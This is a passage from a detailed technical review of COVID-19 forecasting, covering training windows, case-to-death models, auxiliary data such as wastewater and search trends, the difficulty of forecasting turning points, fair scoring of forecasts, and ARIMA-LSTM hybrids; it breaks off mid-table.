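A new variant makes cases grow faster than past growth suggests, and a lockdown makes them grow more slowly. Vaccination reduces the number of deaths that follow a given number of cases. Each change makes coefficients estimated from older data wrong. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) concludes that such policy changes reduce forecast accuracy.

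Forecasters can shorten the training window so that the model forgets old conditions sooner, but fewer data make the estimates noisier. Suppose a forecaster estimates the current weekly growth rate as the average of the last n weekly changes in log cases. Each change contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the true growth rate drifts by δ a week. The noise in the average shrinks to 0.15/√n. But the data are (n − 1)/2 weeks old on average, so the estimate trails the true rate by δ(n − 1)/2. The expected squared error is

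0.15²/n + δ²(n − 1)²/4

and its square root is the typical error in the growth rate:

| Drift in the growth rate per week | 3-week window | 8-week window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.183 |

The eight-week window is better when conditions change slowly and much worse when they change quickly. If the growth rate falls by 0.05 a week, an epidemic that was doubling every two weeks levels off in seven weeks, which is not unusual. The forecaster has to choose the window before knowing how quickly conditions will change.

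Training windows in published models range from 21 days, in the pooled autoregression for US hospital regions, to 8 or 10 weeks, in the University of Virginia's linear county models. Congdon (2022), in *A spatio-temporal autoregressive model for monitoring and predicting COVID infection rates*, instead let the autoregressive coefficients vary over time and between places, and applied the model to 144 English local authorities during the Alpha wave.

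Ensembles that weight models by recent accuracy face the same trade-off. Adiga, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasting Model Performance Using Auxiliary Data Sources*, reviewed the Virginia team's own system and found that, after conditions changed, it needed several weeks of forecasts before it gave more weight to the model that had become the best. They also found that the LSTM was slow to respond to a change but then learned the new pattern quickly.

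Another response is to give the model data on the change itself. Du and colleagues split each state's cases by variant and gave their LSTM a separate series for each major one. They tested this on the 39 states that had sequenced at least 5% of their cases in the summer of 2021. During the Delta wave, the extra series made forecasts more accurate in most of those states, starting about two weeks after Delta's average share passed 15%. Once Delta's share reached 100%, the version with variant data became less accurate than the version without it. The series for the older variants had suddenly dropped to zero, and the network probably needed time to adjust.

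The experiment assumed that variant data arrive after seven days, but the average delay was 26 days. Omicron went from its first appearance to nearly all US cases in about a month, so with a 26-day delay, most of that growth would have happened before the model received data on it.

### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Hub forecasts of deaths lost less accuracy than forecasts of cases as the horizon grew. Yogurtcu, Rodriguez Messan and colleagues (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models*, also found higher scores for deaths in US forecasts up to January 2021. However, they compared running totals of deaths with new weekly cases, which favours deaths regardless of the model.

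The delay between a case report and a death helps explain the size of the error in death forecasts. If everyone who dies does so 18 days after entering the case count, all the deaths of the next 18 days will be among people already in the data, and a forecaster can predict them by multiplying known cases by the share who die. Deaths on day 28 depend on cases reported on day 10, which are not yet known.

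Bosse and colleagues built a model on this idea for Germany and Poland:

D(t) = ρ × [ w₁ C(t−1) + w₂ C(t−2) + … ]

Here C is daily reported cases, D is expected deaths, ρ is the share of reported cases that end in death, and each w is the share of those deaths that occur a given number of days after the report. This convolution model resembles the deaths equation of a VAR without past deaths, but its weights must follow a plausible delay curve instead of each varying freely. When the sum includes days after the latest data, the model uses forecast cases for C.

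Those forecasts came from a second model, the renewal model, which estimates the reproduction number and holds it constant. It also forecast deaths from past deaths alone. Bosse and colleagues submitted forecasts weekly from October 2020 to March 2021 and compared them with the human crowd's forecasts and with the median of the other teams' models in the German and Polish hub. They asked people for similar forecasts in a later UK study, from May to August 2021. The table gives the WIS two weeks ahead, divided by the WIS of the hub's ensemble.

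| Forecast | Cases, Germany and Poland | Deaths, Germany and Poland | Cases, UK | Deaths, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 | – | – |
| Convolution model | – | 1.22 | – | – |
| Human forecast of Rₜ, converted by a model | – | – | 1.20 | 2.10 |

In Germany and Poland, using cases to forecast deaths cut the error by about a third, from 1.79 to 1.22. The convolution model also beat the crowd of human forecasters one and two weeks ahead, but the crowd was better at three and four weeks, when the model had to rely increasingly on forecast cases. A VAR also has to rely more on forecast cases at longer horizons.

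Neither model forecast deaths more accurately than the hub's ensemble. The comparison covers less than three months in two countries, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

#### People against models

The crowd's advantage in forecasting cases in Germany and Poland probably came from information other than past case counts. Germany announced a partial lockdown on 2 November 2020 and tightened its testing criteria on 11 November. A model fitted to past counts could reflect either change only after it had affected the counts. Every method overshot when cases stopped rising that month, but the crowd adjusted fastest and the hub's ensemble slowest.

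The crowd was small, with a median of six forecasters per target, and the only two people who took part every week had co-written the study. The crowd forecast also averaged several people's predictions, while each of the two models produced its forecast alone, so it is fairer to compare the crowd with the hub's ensemble.

The UK results did not repeat the pattern. Over 13 weeks, direct forecasts from 90 participants were slightly worse than the hub's ensemble on cases and better on deaths. On a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to errors at the peak, they were slightly better on cases too, at 0.96, and about equal on deaths. The UK hub ensemble included a version of the crowd's forecasts, which narrows any gap between them. People with outside information can match an ensemble of models, but these two small studies do not show that they reliably beat it on cases or deaths.

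### When deaths per case change

The last row of the table shows how the link between cases and deaths can fail. In this part of the UK study, participants forecast the reproduction number, and a simulation used it to calculate cases. The simulation then calculated deaths from cases by applying a delay and a ratio of deaths to cases. The software estimated that ratio from the latest four weeks and held it constant for the next four.

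UK cases peaked on 17 July 2021 and then fell before rising again. Deaths had no matching peak and climbed steadily until the study ended in September. The converted forecasts were too high in June and July and too low in August. Their weighted interval score (WIS) for deaths was 2.1 times that of the ensemble, and their 50% intervals contained 15% of outcomes. Most participants who also forecast deaths directly did better with their direct forecasts.

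Vaccination and past infection protected people better against death than against infection. At the same time, cases shifted towards younger people, partly in connection with the European football championship. Estimates of how deadly Delta was compared with Alpha conflict. Participants also could not see the deaths that their forecasts implied or adjust the ratio, and the study cannot separate this design flaw from the other causes.

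A VAR fitted to growth rates would also make errors during such a change, but smaller ones. Suppose the share of cases that end in death halves over four weeks. Each week, deaths then grow by 0.17 less on the logarithmic scale than cases imply, and a four-week forecast made at the start ends up twice too high. Once the share settles, the VAR's forecasts become accurate again because they start from the latest death count. Forecasts from a model that multiplies cases by a ratio stay too high until the old data leave its training window.

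Omicron changed the ratio of deaths to cases more abruptly. In Jakarta, a model that had learned this ratio during the Delta wave would have forecast far too many deaths.

### Do extra inputs help?

An extra input can improve a forecast only if it contains information that past counts lack. A high correlation with cases does not show that it does, because last week's cases also correlate highly with this week's and may already provide the same information.

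#### Claims, surveys and searches

*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* tests the effect of adding one indicator at a time to the three-lag autoregression, each with the same three lags. Three indicators came from insurance claims for doctor visits. The others were a Facebook survey that asked whether people knew someone locally who was ill, and Google searches for loss of smell or taste. All the models used the same regions and dates, from June to December 2020, so only the added input differed.

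Most of the indicators lowered the error, but not by much. Even the best models had an average WIS only about 20% below the last-value baseline, and this lead shrank to about 10% three weeks ahead. One of the claims indicators gave almost no gain because it was heavily revised. Replacing the indicators with random noise removed the gains, so the improvement came from the information in the indicators. The improvement was less clear for whole states, where counts are larger and past cases already predict well.

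The gains came mostly when cases were flat or falling. During rises, only the Google search data improved the average forecast. That result is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the search data with no delay, although Google published them at least a week late throughout 2020. The search data were also missing for about two thirds of the regions on average, and the researchers filled those gaps with zeros.

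The most useful indicator also changed from wave to wave. Adiga, Kaur and colleagues measured how much each signal's past values reduced uncertainty about future cases, beyond what past cases already did. Doctor visits and hospital admissions were the most informative during the Delta surge. During Omicron, Google searches were slightly more informative than the other signals, which were about equal. They conclude that forecasters need to identify the leading signals again as new data arrive.

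*Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) cites a 2014 study in which tweets about influenza cut the one-week forecast error by roughly 30%, but warns that social media users are not representative and that misinformation can distort the signal.

#### Mobility and weather

Evidence on whether mobility data reduce forecast error is mixed. Nikparvar and colleagues trained their county LSTM with and without mobile-phone data on visits to shops and other places. Adding these data lowered the error for cases but slightly raised it for deaths. They suggest that the three-week input window was too short for deaths, which respond to mobility later. They tested the model on only one four-week period, in August and September 2020. That period was probably unusual, because the errors with mobility data were smaller for weeks three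 and four than for week one, and errors normally grow with the horizon.

In a year of tests by Du and colleagues, an LSTM was least accurate with only epidemiological data. Adding mobility and survey data improved it, especially at longer horizons. Temperature and rainfall did not help between August 2020 and February 2021 but did between February and August 2021, possibly because behaviour and immunity outweighed the weather in the first year of the pandemic. The importance of each input also changed unpredictably from week to week, so it is hard to know in advance which ones to include.

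An input that seems new may be a transformation of an old one. Aragão, dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *National Holidays and Social Mobility Behaviors*, forecast daily deaths in Brazil for the next 14 days with an LSTM. With cases as the only input, the RMSE was 214.58 deaths. Adding a reproduction number lowered it by 19%, to 173.84. But they had calculated the reproduction number by fitting a compartmental model to the reported counts, so it contained little or no new information. The gain may still be real, because a network can use a smooth estimate of transmission more easily than noisy counts. However, they compared many sets of inputs on the same final 28 days, so the best result is partly luck.

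#### Wastewater

People shed the virus whether or not they are tested, so changes in testing rules don't affect wastewater data. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* (Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from June 2022 to the end of 2023. Virus levels in wastewater had a correlation of up to 0.86 with hospital admissions and led them by up to eight days, but adding them did not significantly improve any forecast. An ARIMA model without wastewater was the most accurate, with a MAPE of 4.76% for forecasts up to seven days ahead. This error looks smaller than it otherwise would because the target was a trailing seven-day average that partly contains known counts.

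Past admissions probably already contained most of the predictive information in the wastewater data. The wastewater data also had only one value per week, an average of Monday and Wednesday samples, which uses up part of an eight-day lead.

A US study, *Wastewater surveillance provides 10 days forecasting of COVID-19*, had a more favourable result. Models with wastewater data predicted hospital admissions 15% more accurately than models with clinical cases alone. This baseline was easier to beat than the German one because it used cases instead of past admissions. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring* describes a test in which models with wastewater and environmental data beat a naive baseline by 21% at one site and by almost nothing at another.

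The CDC has since added wastewater data to its forecasts of hospital admissions, according to its *Flush with Data*. These data may be more useful now than in 2020, because few people still take the tests that produce case counts.

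## Can these models anticipate a turning point?

Forecasts are most useful shortly before a trend changes, while hospitals still have time to add staff or postpone operations, but real-time case forecasts were least reliable then. Forecasts of hospital admissions and deaths did better when forecasters had an earlier signal, such as cases or calls to a health line, that had already changed direction.

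### Case forecasts in the United States

Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between August 2020 and December 2021. Of these forecasts, 97% were for counties. The evaluation included only teams that had forecast at least half of the weeks.

Seven of 22 teams had a lower relative WIS than the last-value baseline when forecasting cases for the states, and 11 did for the country as a whole. The abstract of the case study describes most case forecasts as better than the baseline, but the results for the states contradict this. For deaths, 18 of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated had a relative WIS below 1.

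Case forecasts were more overconfident than death forecasts. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale, and one team's 95% intervals contained only 23%. LNQ-ens1 was the only entry whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes for the country, the states and the large counties. It combined three machine-learning models, which its team weighted by hand each week. The team stopped submitting in June 2021, so LNQ-ens1 never forecast the Delta or Omicron waves. Its coverage figures, unlike its relative WIS, are not adjusted for the missing weeks.

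The worst failures came when cases were rising fast. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the hub ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the states' outcomes even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again while the Delta and Omicron waves were growing. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts after December 2021. The last ensemble forecasts it posted that month had the highest WIS of the whole period, and at every horizon most places reported counts outside the 95% interval.

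The Forecast Hub had already shortened the horizon of its official case forecasts from four weeks to two on 6 September 2021, and to one week by 27 September, according to Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who included the hub's leaders. They settled on an informal rule that a published forecast's 95% intervals should never contain fewer than half of the outcomes for more than three consecutive weeks. Almost all the suspended forecasts had broken this rule. The hub's leaders chose it after looking at the results, so it describes the failure but is not an independent test of it.

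It makes sense to look at runs of weeks because the states' outcomes in any one week are correlated, and a single surprise can lower coverage everywhere even for a sound model. Several bad weeks in a row, in more than one wave, are evidence of a fault in the forecasts. Over the whole period, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of case outcomes three and four weeks ahead, and 88% of death outcomes four weeks ahead.

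### How phases are assigned and what happened in each

Lopez and colleagues classed each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir, using the 90% probability rule for Rₜ described earlier. They used the median of the Rₜ estimates for each Wednesday in a public archive, which held several estimates for the same date because its maintainers kept updating them. They also classed the weeks in a brief pause between two increasing periods as increasing. The following invented sequence shows the effect.

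| Week | Probability that Rₜ is above 1 | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | increasing |
| 2 | 97% | increasing |
| 3 | 70% | increasing |
| 4 | 94% | increasing |
| 5 | 60% | peak |
| 6 | 25% | peak |
| 7 | 4% | decreasing |

Weeks 3 and 5 look much the same when they happen. Only later weeks show that week 3 was a pause and week 5 was the start of the peak, so a forecaster in week 5 could not have used this label.

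The WIS grows with case counts, so Lopez and colleagues fitted a regression for each team that adjusted the score for the number of cases and the forecast horizon. Most teams scored worst when cases were rising and next worst when they were falling. They generally forecast too few cases during growth and too many during decline. Only LNQ-ens1 and the hub ensemble scored better than the baseline in all four phases. The ensemble often predicted that a rise or fall was possible or probable but underestimated its speed.

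Lopez and colleagues also checked whether forecasts pointed in the right direction. They counted a forecast as increasing if the lower end of its 50% interval was above the latest count, so the forecast probability of a rise was at least 75%. Most forecasts were not that definite in either direction. Forecasts of an increase were most common for peak weeks, when cases were about to stop rising, followed by increasing weeks. Forecasts of a decrease were likewise common for nadirs.

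A model that extends recent growth will produce this pattern. It forecasts little growth early in a wave, when there has been little recent growth, and more by the peak, after several weeks of growth. The one-lag VAR in the earlier worked example behaves the same way.

The results hardly changed when Lopez and colleagues left out weeks with revised or outlying counts, so data errors do not explain them. A more likely cause is that only three of the 26 models assumed any change in people's behaviour during the forecast period. Reich and colleagues report that Karlen-pypm, which included data on circulating variants, predicted upswings fairly accurately but often forecast far too many cases near the peak.

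### LSTM, autoregressive and SEIR models in each phase

The University of Virginia's six-model system shows more clearly than the hub's data how each type of model behaves at a turning point. *Phase-Informed Bayesian Ensemble Models Improve Performance of COVID-19 Forecasts* (Adiga, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) examines the system's forecasts from August 2020 to October 2021, dividing the period into surges, plateaus and declines.

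The team measured each model's contribution with a method based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings among its members. For each of the 31 combinations of the other five models, they ran the ensemble with and without the model in question, and they took the average change in the percentage error as its contribution. This is more informative than their earlier experiment, which removed only the leading model from the full set, because a model's value depends on which others are present.

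ARIMA and the LSTM reduced the error most over the whole period. The models' strengths depended on the phase:

| Model | Where it did well | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressions and ensemble Kalman filter | relatively steady periods | rapid change |
| LSTM | after it had seen some weeks of the new phase | the first weeks after a change |
| SEIR | the start of a surge | later in the surge and in the decline, when it forecast too many cases |

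Because the SEIR model holds the recent transmission rate constant, it matches the exponential growth at the start of a surge and overshoots once growth slows. Its early success also made the combined forecast worse, because the model still had a high weight when it began to overshoot.

The LSTM's delay probably comes from its training data. When a surge starts, nearly all of its training windows come from the previous phase, and each week adds only a few from the new one. An LSTM that needs several weeks of data from a new phase to forecast well will miss the turning point.

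### Weighting the models by phase

Adiga and colleagues tried to remove the delay by changing which past weeks determine the models' weights. The original system uses the latest few weeks, regardless of phase. The new version uses every past week in the same phase as the current one, so during a surge it weights the models by how well they did in earlier surges.

Suppose the SEIR model typically gets 70% of the credit in surge weeks and 20% in plateau weeks, and the original system averages over five weeks. When a surge follows a long plateau, the SEIR model's weight starts at 20%. It reaches 40% after two surge weeks and 70% after five, when the model may already be overshooting. The phase-based version can use the 70% weight as soon as it classifies the current week as a surge.

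Adiga and colleagues identify the phase by fitting a series of straight lines to the weekly counts, with an algorithm choosing where the slope changes. They class a segment as a surge if cases rise by at least 10% from its start to its end, a decline if they fall by at least 10%, and a plateau otherwise. They refit only the most recent part each week, so older labels stay fixed.

This procedure detects a turn after it has happened. At the peak, the latest segment still slopes upward, and the system keeps using surge weights until enough falling counts arrive. It could still forecast a peak better than the original ensemble, because the surge weights also reflect the final weeks of past surges, when the SEIR model did badly. Adiga and colleagues show two counties, Virginia Beach and Miami-Dade, where the original ensemble overshot at the peak and the new one followed the turn fairly well,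 but two chosen examples are weak evidence that it does so generally.

The average gain was small. The median absolute error across counties was "slightly smaller or comparable" over the whole period and in the Delta and Omicron surges. Adiga and colleagues also ranked the new ensemble against the models in the Forecast Hub, using the median WIS across counties in each week. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the median ranks were:

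| Period | Median rank of the phase-based ensemble |
|---|---|
| All forecast weeks | 6 to 7, about the same as the original |
| Delta surge, 15 July to 15 August 2021 | 4 of 9 |
| Omicron surge, 15 December 2021 to 15 January 2022 | 1 of 6 |

The abstract gives the Delta rank as third, but the results section and figure caption give it as fourth. Each surge period contains only about five weekly forecasts, which share much of their data. If the six models in the Omicron comparison were equally good, each would have had a one in six chance of ranking first. Adiga and colleagues also designed the method after both surges, knowing that most models had failed during them. The ranks suggest that phase-based weights may help during a rise, but they need testing on a wave that began after the design was fixed.

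### Admissions and deaths can turn after an earlier signal

Hospital admissions in England provide a better test of how well models forecast peaks, because forecasters there compared extrapolation with leading indicators through two complete waves. *Real-time COVID-19 hospital admissions forecasting with leading indicators and ensemble methods* (Mellor, Christie and colleagues, 2023) describes the models that the UK Health Security Agency used in 2022. The first wave ran from May to September 2022 and peaked at over 1,200 admissions a day. The second, that winter, peaked at about 600.

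Two of the models used only past admissions. They estimated the current growth rate r and extended it:

H(t + h) = H(t) × e^(rh)

where H is daily admissions and h is the number of days ahead. An ARIMA model of log counts with two rounds of differencing makes a similar assumption. Suppose that admissions stand at 1,000 a day and have been growing by 4% a day. The forecast for two weeks later is about 1,750. If admissions instead peak today and fall by 2% a day, the outcome is about 760, and the forecast is 2.3 times too high.

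The other models added Google searches for COVID-19 symptoms, calls to NHS 111 (England's non-emergency health line) or assessments on its website. They related future admissions to indicator values that were already available, so a fall in searches could lower the forecast before admissions fell. The table shows the average interval score of forecasts for individual hospital trusts; lower scores are better. The combined forecast is the mean of the forecasts from the pooled growth model, the search model and the two NHS 111 models.

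| Model | Summer 2022: 7 days | 14 days | 21 days | Winter 2022–23: 7 days | 14 days | 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth extended, each trust separately | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Growth extended, trusts pooled by region | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| With Google searches | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| With NHS 111 online | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
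| Mean of four models | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

In the summer wave, the pooled growth model was more accurate than the indicator models at seven days, at least as accurate at 14 and less accurate at 21. Its largest errors came at the peak, where it substantially overshot. The indicator models mostly avoided overshooting, but their forecasts rose too slowly while the wave was growing. Because the two kinds of model erred in opposite directions, the average of their forecasts was more accurate than either in every period of the wave.

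In the summer, the combined forecasts three weeks ahead beat the individual models two weeks ahead (0.99 against 1.02 at best), as Mellor and colleagues conclude, but in the winter they did not (0.80 against 0.74). Mellor and colleagues also write that pure time-series models such as ARIMA cannot anticipate turning points. They did not test one, but their results support this claim for models that extend recent growth.

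An indicator that led cases or deaths in past data may not give early warning in practice. In later recommendations on epidemic surveillance, Mellor and colleagues distinguish three kinds of lead. An association lead means that the indicator moved before the target in past data. A predictive lead means that it improves forecasts on data the model has not seen. An operational lead is a predictive lead that remains after reporting delays and revisions. For example, an indicator that moves two weeks before the target but is reported a week late has an operational lead of only one week.

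Some indicators peak before their target only because of how the two are counted. Hospital admissions, for example, peak before the number of occupied beds because patients stay for several days. A model could use that delay to forecast bed numbers, but admissions give no separate evidence about the epidemic. The relation between indicator and target can also shift when a variant causes milder disease or when publicity prompts healthy people to search for symptoms online.

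Reported cases are an unusually dependable leading signal for deaths, and 24 of the 28 US death models that Cramer and colleagues scored used case data. According to Reich and colleagues, the hub ensemble's advantage over the baseline for deaths grew from 33% one week ahead to 47% four weeks ahead. Its advantage for cases and hospital admissions shrank at longer horizons. A VAR that includes cases and deaths can also use cases to anticipate deaths, but it has no similar leading signal for a downturn in cases.

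### Why early data fit very different peaks

Even a correct model with accurate data may be unable to locate a peak in advance. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, showed this with a compartmental model of Spain's first lockdown. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q per day and leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or stop complying. While few people have been infected, the growth rate of infections after t days of lockdown is

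β × [p + q e^(−(p+q)t)] / (p + q) − γ

Here β is the transmission rate and γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. The fraction is the share of people still circulating, which falls from 1 towards p/(p + q). Infections peak if the growth rate reaches zero, so the lockdown produces a peak only if β × p/(p + q) is below γ. Otherwise infections keep growing at a lower rate until the population runs short of susceptible people.

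At first, the slowdown looks much the same in both cases. The table shows the number of infected people as a multiple of the number at the start of the lockdown. Only p varies, and the other parameters keep the values Castro and colleagues used to generate simulated data (β = 0.425, γ = 0.021 and q = 0.062).

| Share of confined people who leave each day (p) | After 18 days | After 60 days | After 120 days | Peak |
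|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70 | 280 | 140 | day 54 |
| 0.3% | 72 | 410 | 430 | day 87 |
| 0.7% | 76 | 870 | 3,600 | none from the lockdown |

After 18 days, the highest and lowest curves differ by 9%, which is easily within the noise of reported counts. After 120 days, they differ by a factor of 26.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools closed. The model matched the past counts well, but its 95% interval ranged from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. Only 26% of the parameter values consistent with the data led to a peak. The epidemic's peak around 18 April does not make the forecast wrong, because a 26% chance is not negligible and Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, after the data ended.

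The forecasts would have remained uncertain even with better data. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on simulated data without noise or gaps and still got a wide range of possible outcomes. The lockdown did not control the simulated epidemic, but the fit left a 3% chance that it did. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range either. With data up to three weeks after the Spanish peak, estimates of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months.

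Some models do not show this uncertainty. The preprint of the same study, *Predictability* (2020), explains that logistic and Gompertz growth curves always level off, so they cannot represent an epidemic that a lockdown slows but does not stop. A forecaster who fits one to a slowing epidemic will get a peak date because the formula always produces one.

ARIMA, VAR and LSTM models fitted to the same 18 days would have no more information about p than the compartmental model did. Training on earlier waves helps only if the next wave is similar. Castro and colleagues' result applies to exact dates, and they accept that forecasters can give probabilities for different outcomes.

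Chance also limits forecasts when few people are infected. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considers outbreaks that are bound to die out and assumes the forecaster knows the parameters exactly. Even then, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than its mean unless the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, is below 0.41. With a reproduction number of 0.8, an outbreak from one case averages five cases, with a standard deviation of about 13. This limit matters less for a national wave, where thousands of chains of infection average out.

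Studies of other outbreaks fit these results. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted S-shaped curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which had two waves, and could detect its three turning points only 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. With data ending on 24 May, one day after the third turn, the estimated total for the second wave was 223 cases. It rose to 271 with data to 29 May and settled near 250 from 2 June. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the final size stabilised only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

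### How to score forecasts of a turn

Scoring models only on the weeks in which a peak occurred rewards a model that always predicts one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated the problem with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, one ignored that information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to the best possible forecast.

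| Forecaster | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, outcomes above 1.64 (the highest 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Ignores the information | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst overall and the best on the extreme outcomes.

The same happens with forecasts of a peak. Suppose a peak follows 10 of 100 weeks. One forecaster always gives a 100% chance of a peak, and another always gives 10%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the peak came and 0 if not.

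| Forecaster | Brier score, 10 weeks with a peak | Brier score, all 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Always 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Lower is better, so the useless alarm wins on the peak weeks alone.

The US evaluation assigned weeks to phases based on what happened to cases, so even a perfect forecaster would tend to predict too few cases in weeks selected because cases were rising. This selection explains part of the poor performance in growth phases, but not all of it, because the 95% intervals also contained too few outcomes when Reich and colleagues counted every week. The Virginia team's surge periods have the same problem, because they include only rapid rises and so favour ensembles that lean towards growth. The ranking over all weeks is more reliable, and in it the new ensemble did about as well as the old one.

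A fair evaluation scores every forecast, including those made in calm weeks. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* does this for upswings, using logistic regression to estimate the probability that a region will be a hotspot on a given day 7 to 21 days ahead. About 27% of the region-days in the study were hotspots. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hotspot received a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen non-hotspot. A model that always gives the same probability has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. All five added indicators improved the AUC overall.

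The AUC measures only how well forecasts rank cases by risk. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged, even though accurate probabilities would then be too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by predicted value and averaging the outcomes in each group. For example, of 50 forecasts that gave a 30% chance of a peak within two weeks, about 15 should have been followed by a peak in that time.

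Evaluators can also group weeks by information available on the forecast date, such as whether cases had risen by 25% over the previous week. Scoring forecasts within these groups does not favour exaggerated ones, because the grouping does not depend on the outcome.

A weighted score is another option when high counts matter most. The continuous ranked probability score, which Banholzer and colleagues used, adds up the squared errors in a forecast's probabilities of exceeding every possible threshold, such as 5,000 or 10,000 cases. The evaluator can give the high thresholds more weight, provided they fix the weights in advance. The score still includes every week, so it penalizes false alarms appropriately. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores for extreme events, but point out that they need full probability forecasts and have no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts.

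### Early-warning signals

Some researchers look for signs of an approaching wave without forecasting the counts. The idea comes from the study of systems near a tipping point, which recover more slowly from small disturbances. In an epidemic, the tipping point is a reproduction number of 1. Suppose a party causes 100 extra infections. With a reproduction number of 0.5, they lead to 50 infections in the next generation, then 25, then about 13. With 0.9, they lead to 90, then 81, then about 73.

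When disturbances last longer, neighbouring counts should become more alike and the series more variable. In a one-lag autoregression, the correlation between neighbouring values equals the coefficient φ, and the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²). If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. Researchers therefore track the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window and treat a sustained rise in either as a warning. The method needs no model of the disease, but it can warn only of the start of a wave, not its peak.

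Tests on COVID-19 data gave mixed results. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, found that early warning indicators generally fell before the second wave in European countries, although theory predicts that they should rise. They explain this with a model in which conditions change again before the epidemic has settled after the first wave, so the after-effects of the first wave hide the signal of the second.

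O'Brien and Clements (2021) had more success with daily cases from 24 countries in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*. They found that a combination of variance, autocorrelation and skewness (a measure of how lopsided the values are) could predict rapid increases in cases, but its reliability varied between waves, depending on how much the system had slowed down beforehand. In *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022) describe an open debate over whether noise and the speed of the approach to the threshold affect the signals. Speed is a particular concern with a new variant, which can push the reproduction number from well below 1 to well above it within weeks, leaving little time for a signal to build up.

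The variance of case data rises with the number of cases, so more testing can look like an early warning signal. Health workers also cannot always tell which patients have the disease, a problem named in the title of *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025).

A 2023 review, *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, found mixed results both for the first wave and for later ones, when testing was more consistent. In one study of the first wave, the indicators missed 62% of the events they should have detected. In another study, they anticipated the emergence of COVID-19 in seven of nine countries, but the study reported neither how early the warnings came nor how many were false. Without the number of false alarms, readers can't tell whether the method detected emergence or just gave warnings all the time.

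## Do hybrid, combined or pretrained models do better?

Combining several forecasts improves accuracy more reliably than adding an LSTM to a linear model. The strongest real-time results of the 2025–26 season also came from an ensemble of forecasting programs that an AI system wrote. There is less evidence for pretrained networks and language models, because few tests compare them with a simple baseline on data they can't have seen in training.

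### Hybrids of a linear model and an LSTM

The usual hybrid has three steps. The forecaster fits an ARIMA model and subtracts its fitted values from the actual counts, which leaves a series of errors called residuals. An LSTM then learns to predict the next residual from the recent ones. The final forecast is the sum of the two:

hybrid forecast = ARIMA forecast + LSTM forecast of the residual

Suppose the ARIMA model forecasts 10,000 cases for Monday but has been about 600 too high on recent Mondays. The LSTM may learn this and predict a residual of −600, so the hybrid forecasts 9,400. The design also eases the ceiling problem described earlier, because only the correction is bounded. But the LSTM can help only if the residuals contain a pattern. Otherwise, it will fit noise.

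*Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting* (Al Mahmud, Noor and colleagues, 2025) tested this design on daily counts from Malaysia between 4 January and 18 September 2021. The ARIMA models used the 219 days up to 10 August, and the last 39 days were the test set. The LSTM had 200 units.

| Series | Measure | ARIMA | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | RMSE | 1,603 | 1,831 | 1,582 |
| Cases | MAPE | 6.55% | 8.09% | 6.43% |
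| Recoveries | MAPE | 8.07% | 11.35% | 8.06% |
| Deaths | RMSE | 60.1 | 155.9 | 59.4 |
| Deaths | MAPE | 14.39% | 42.06% | 15.28% |

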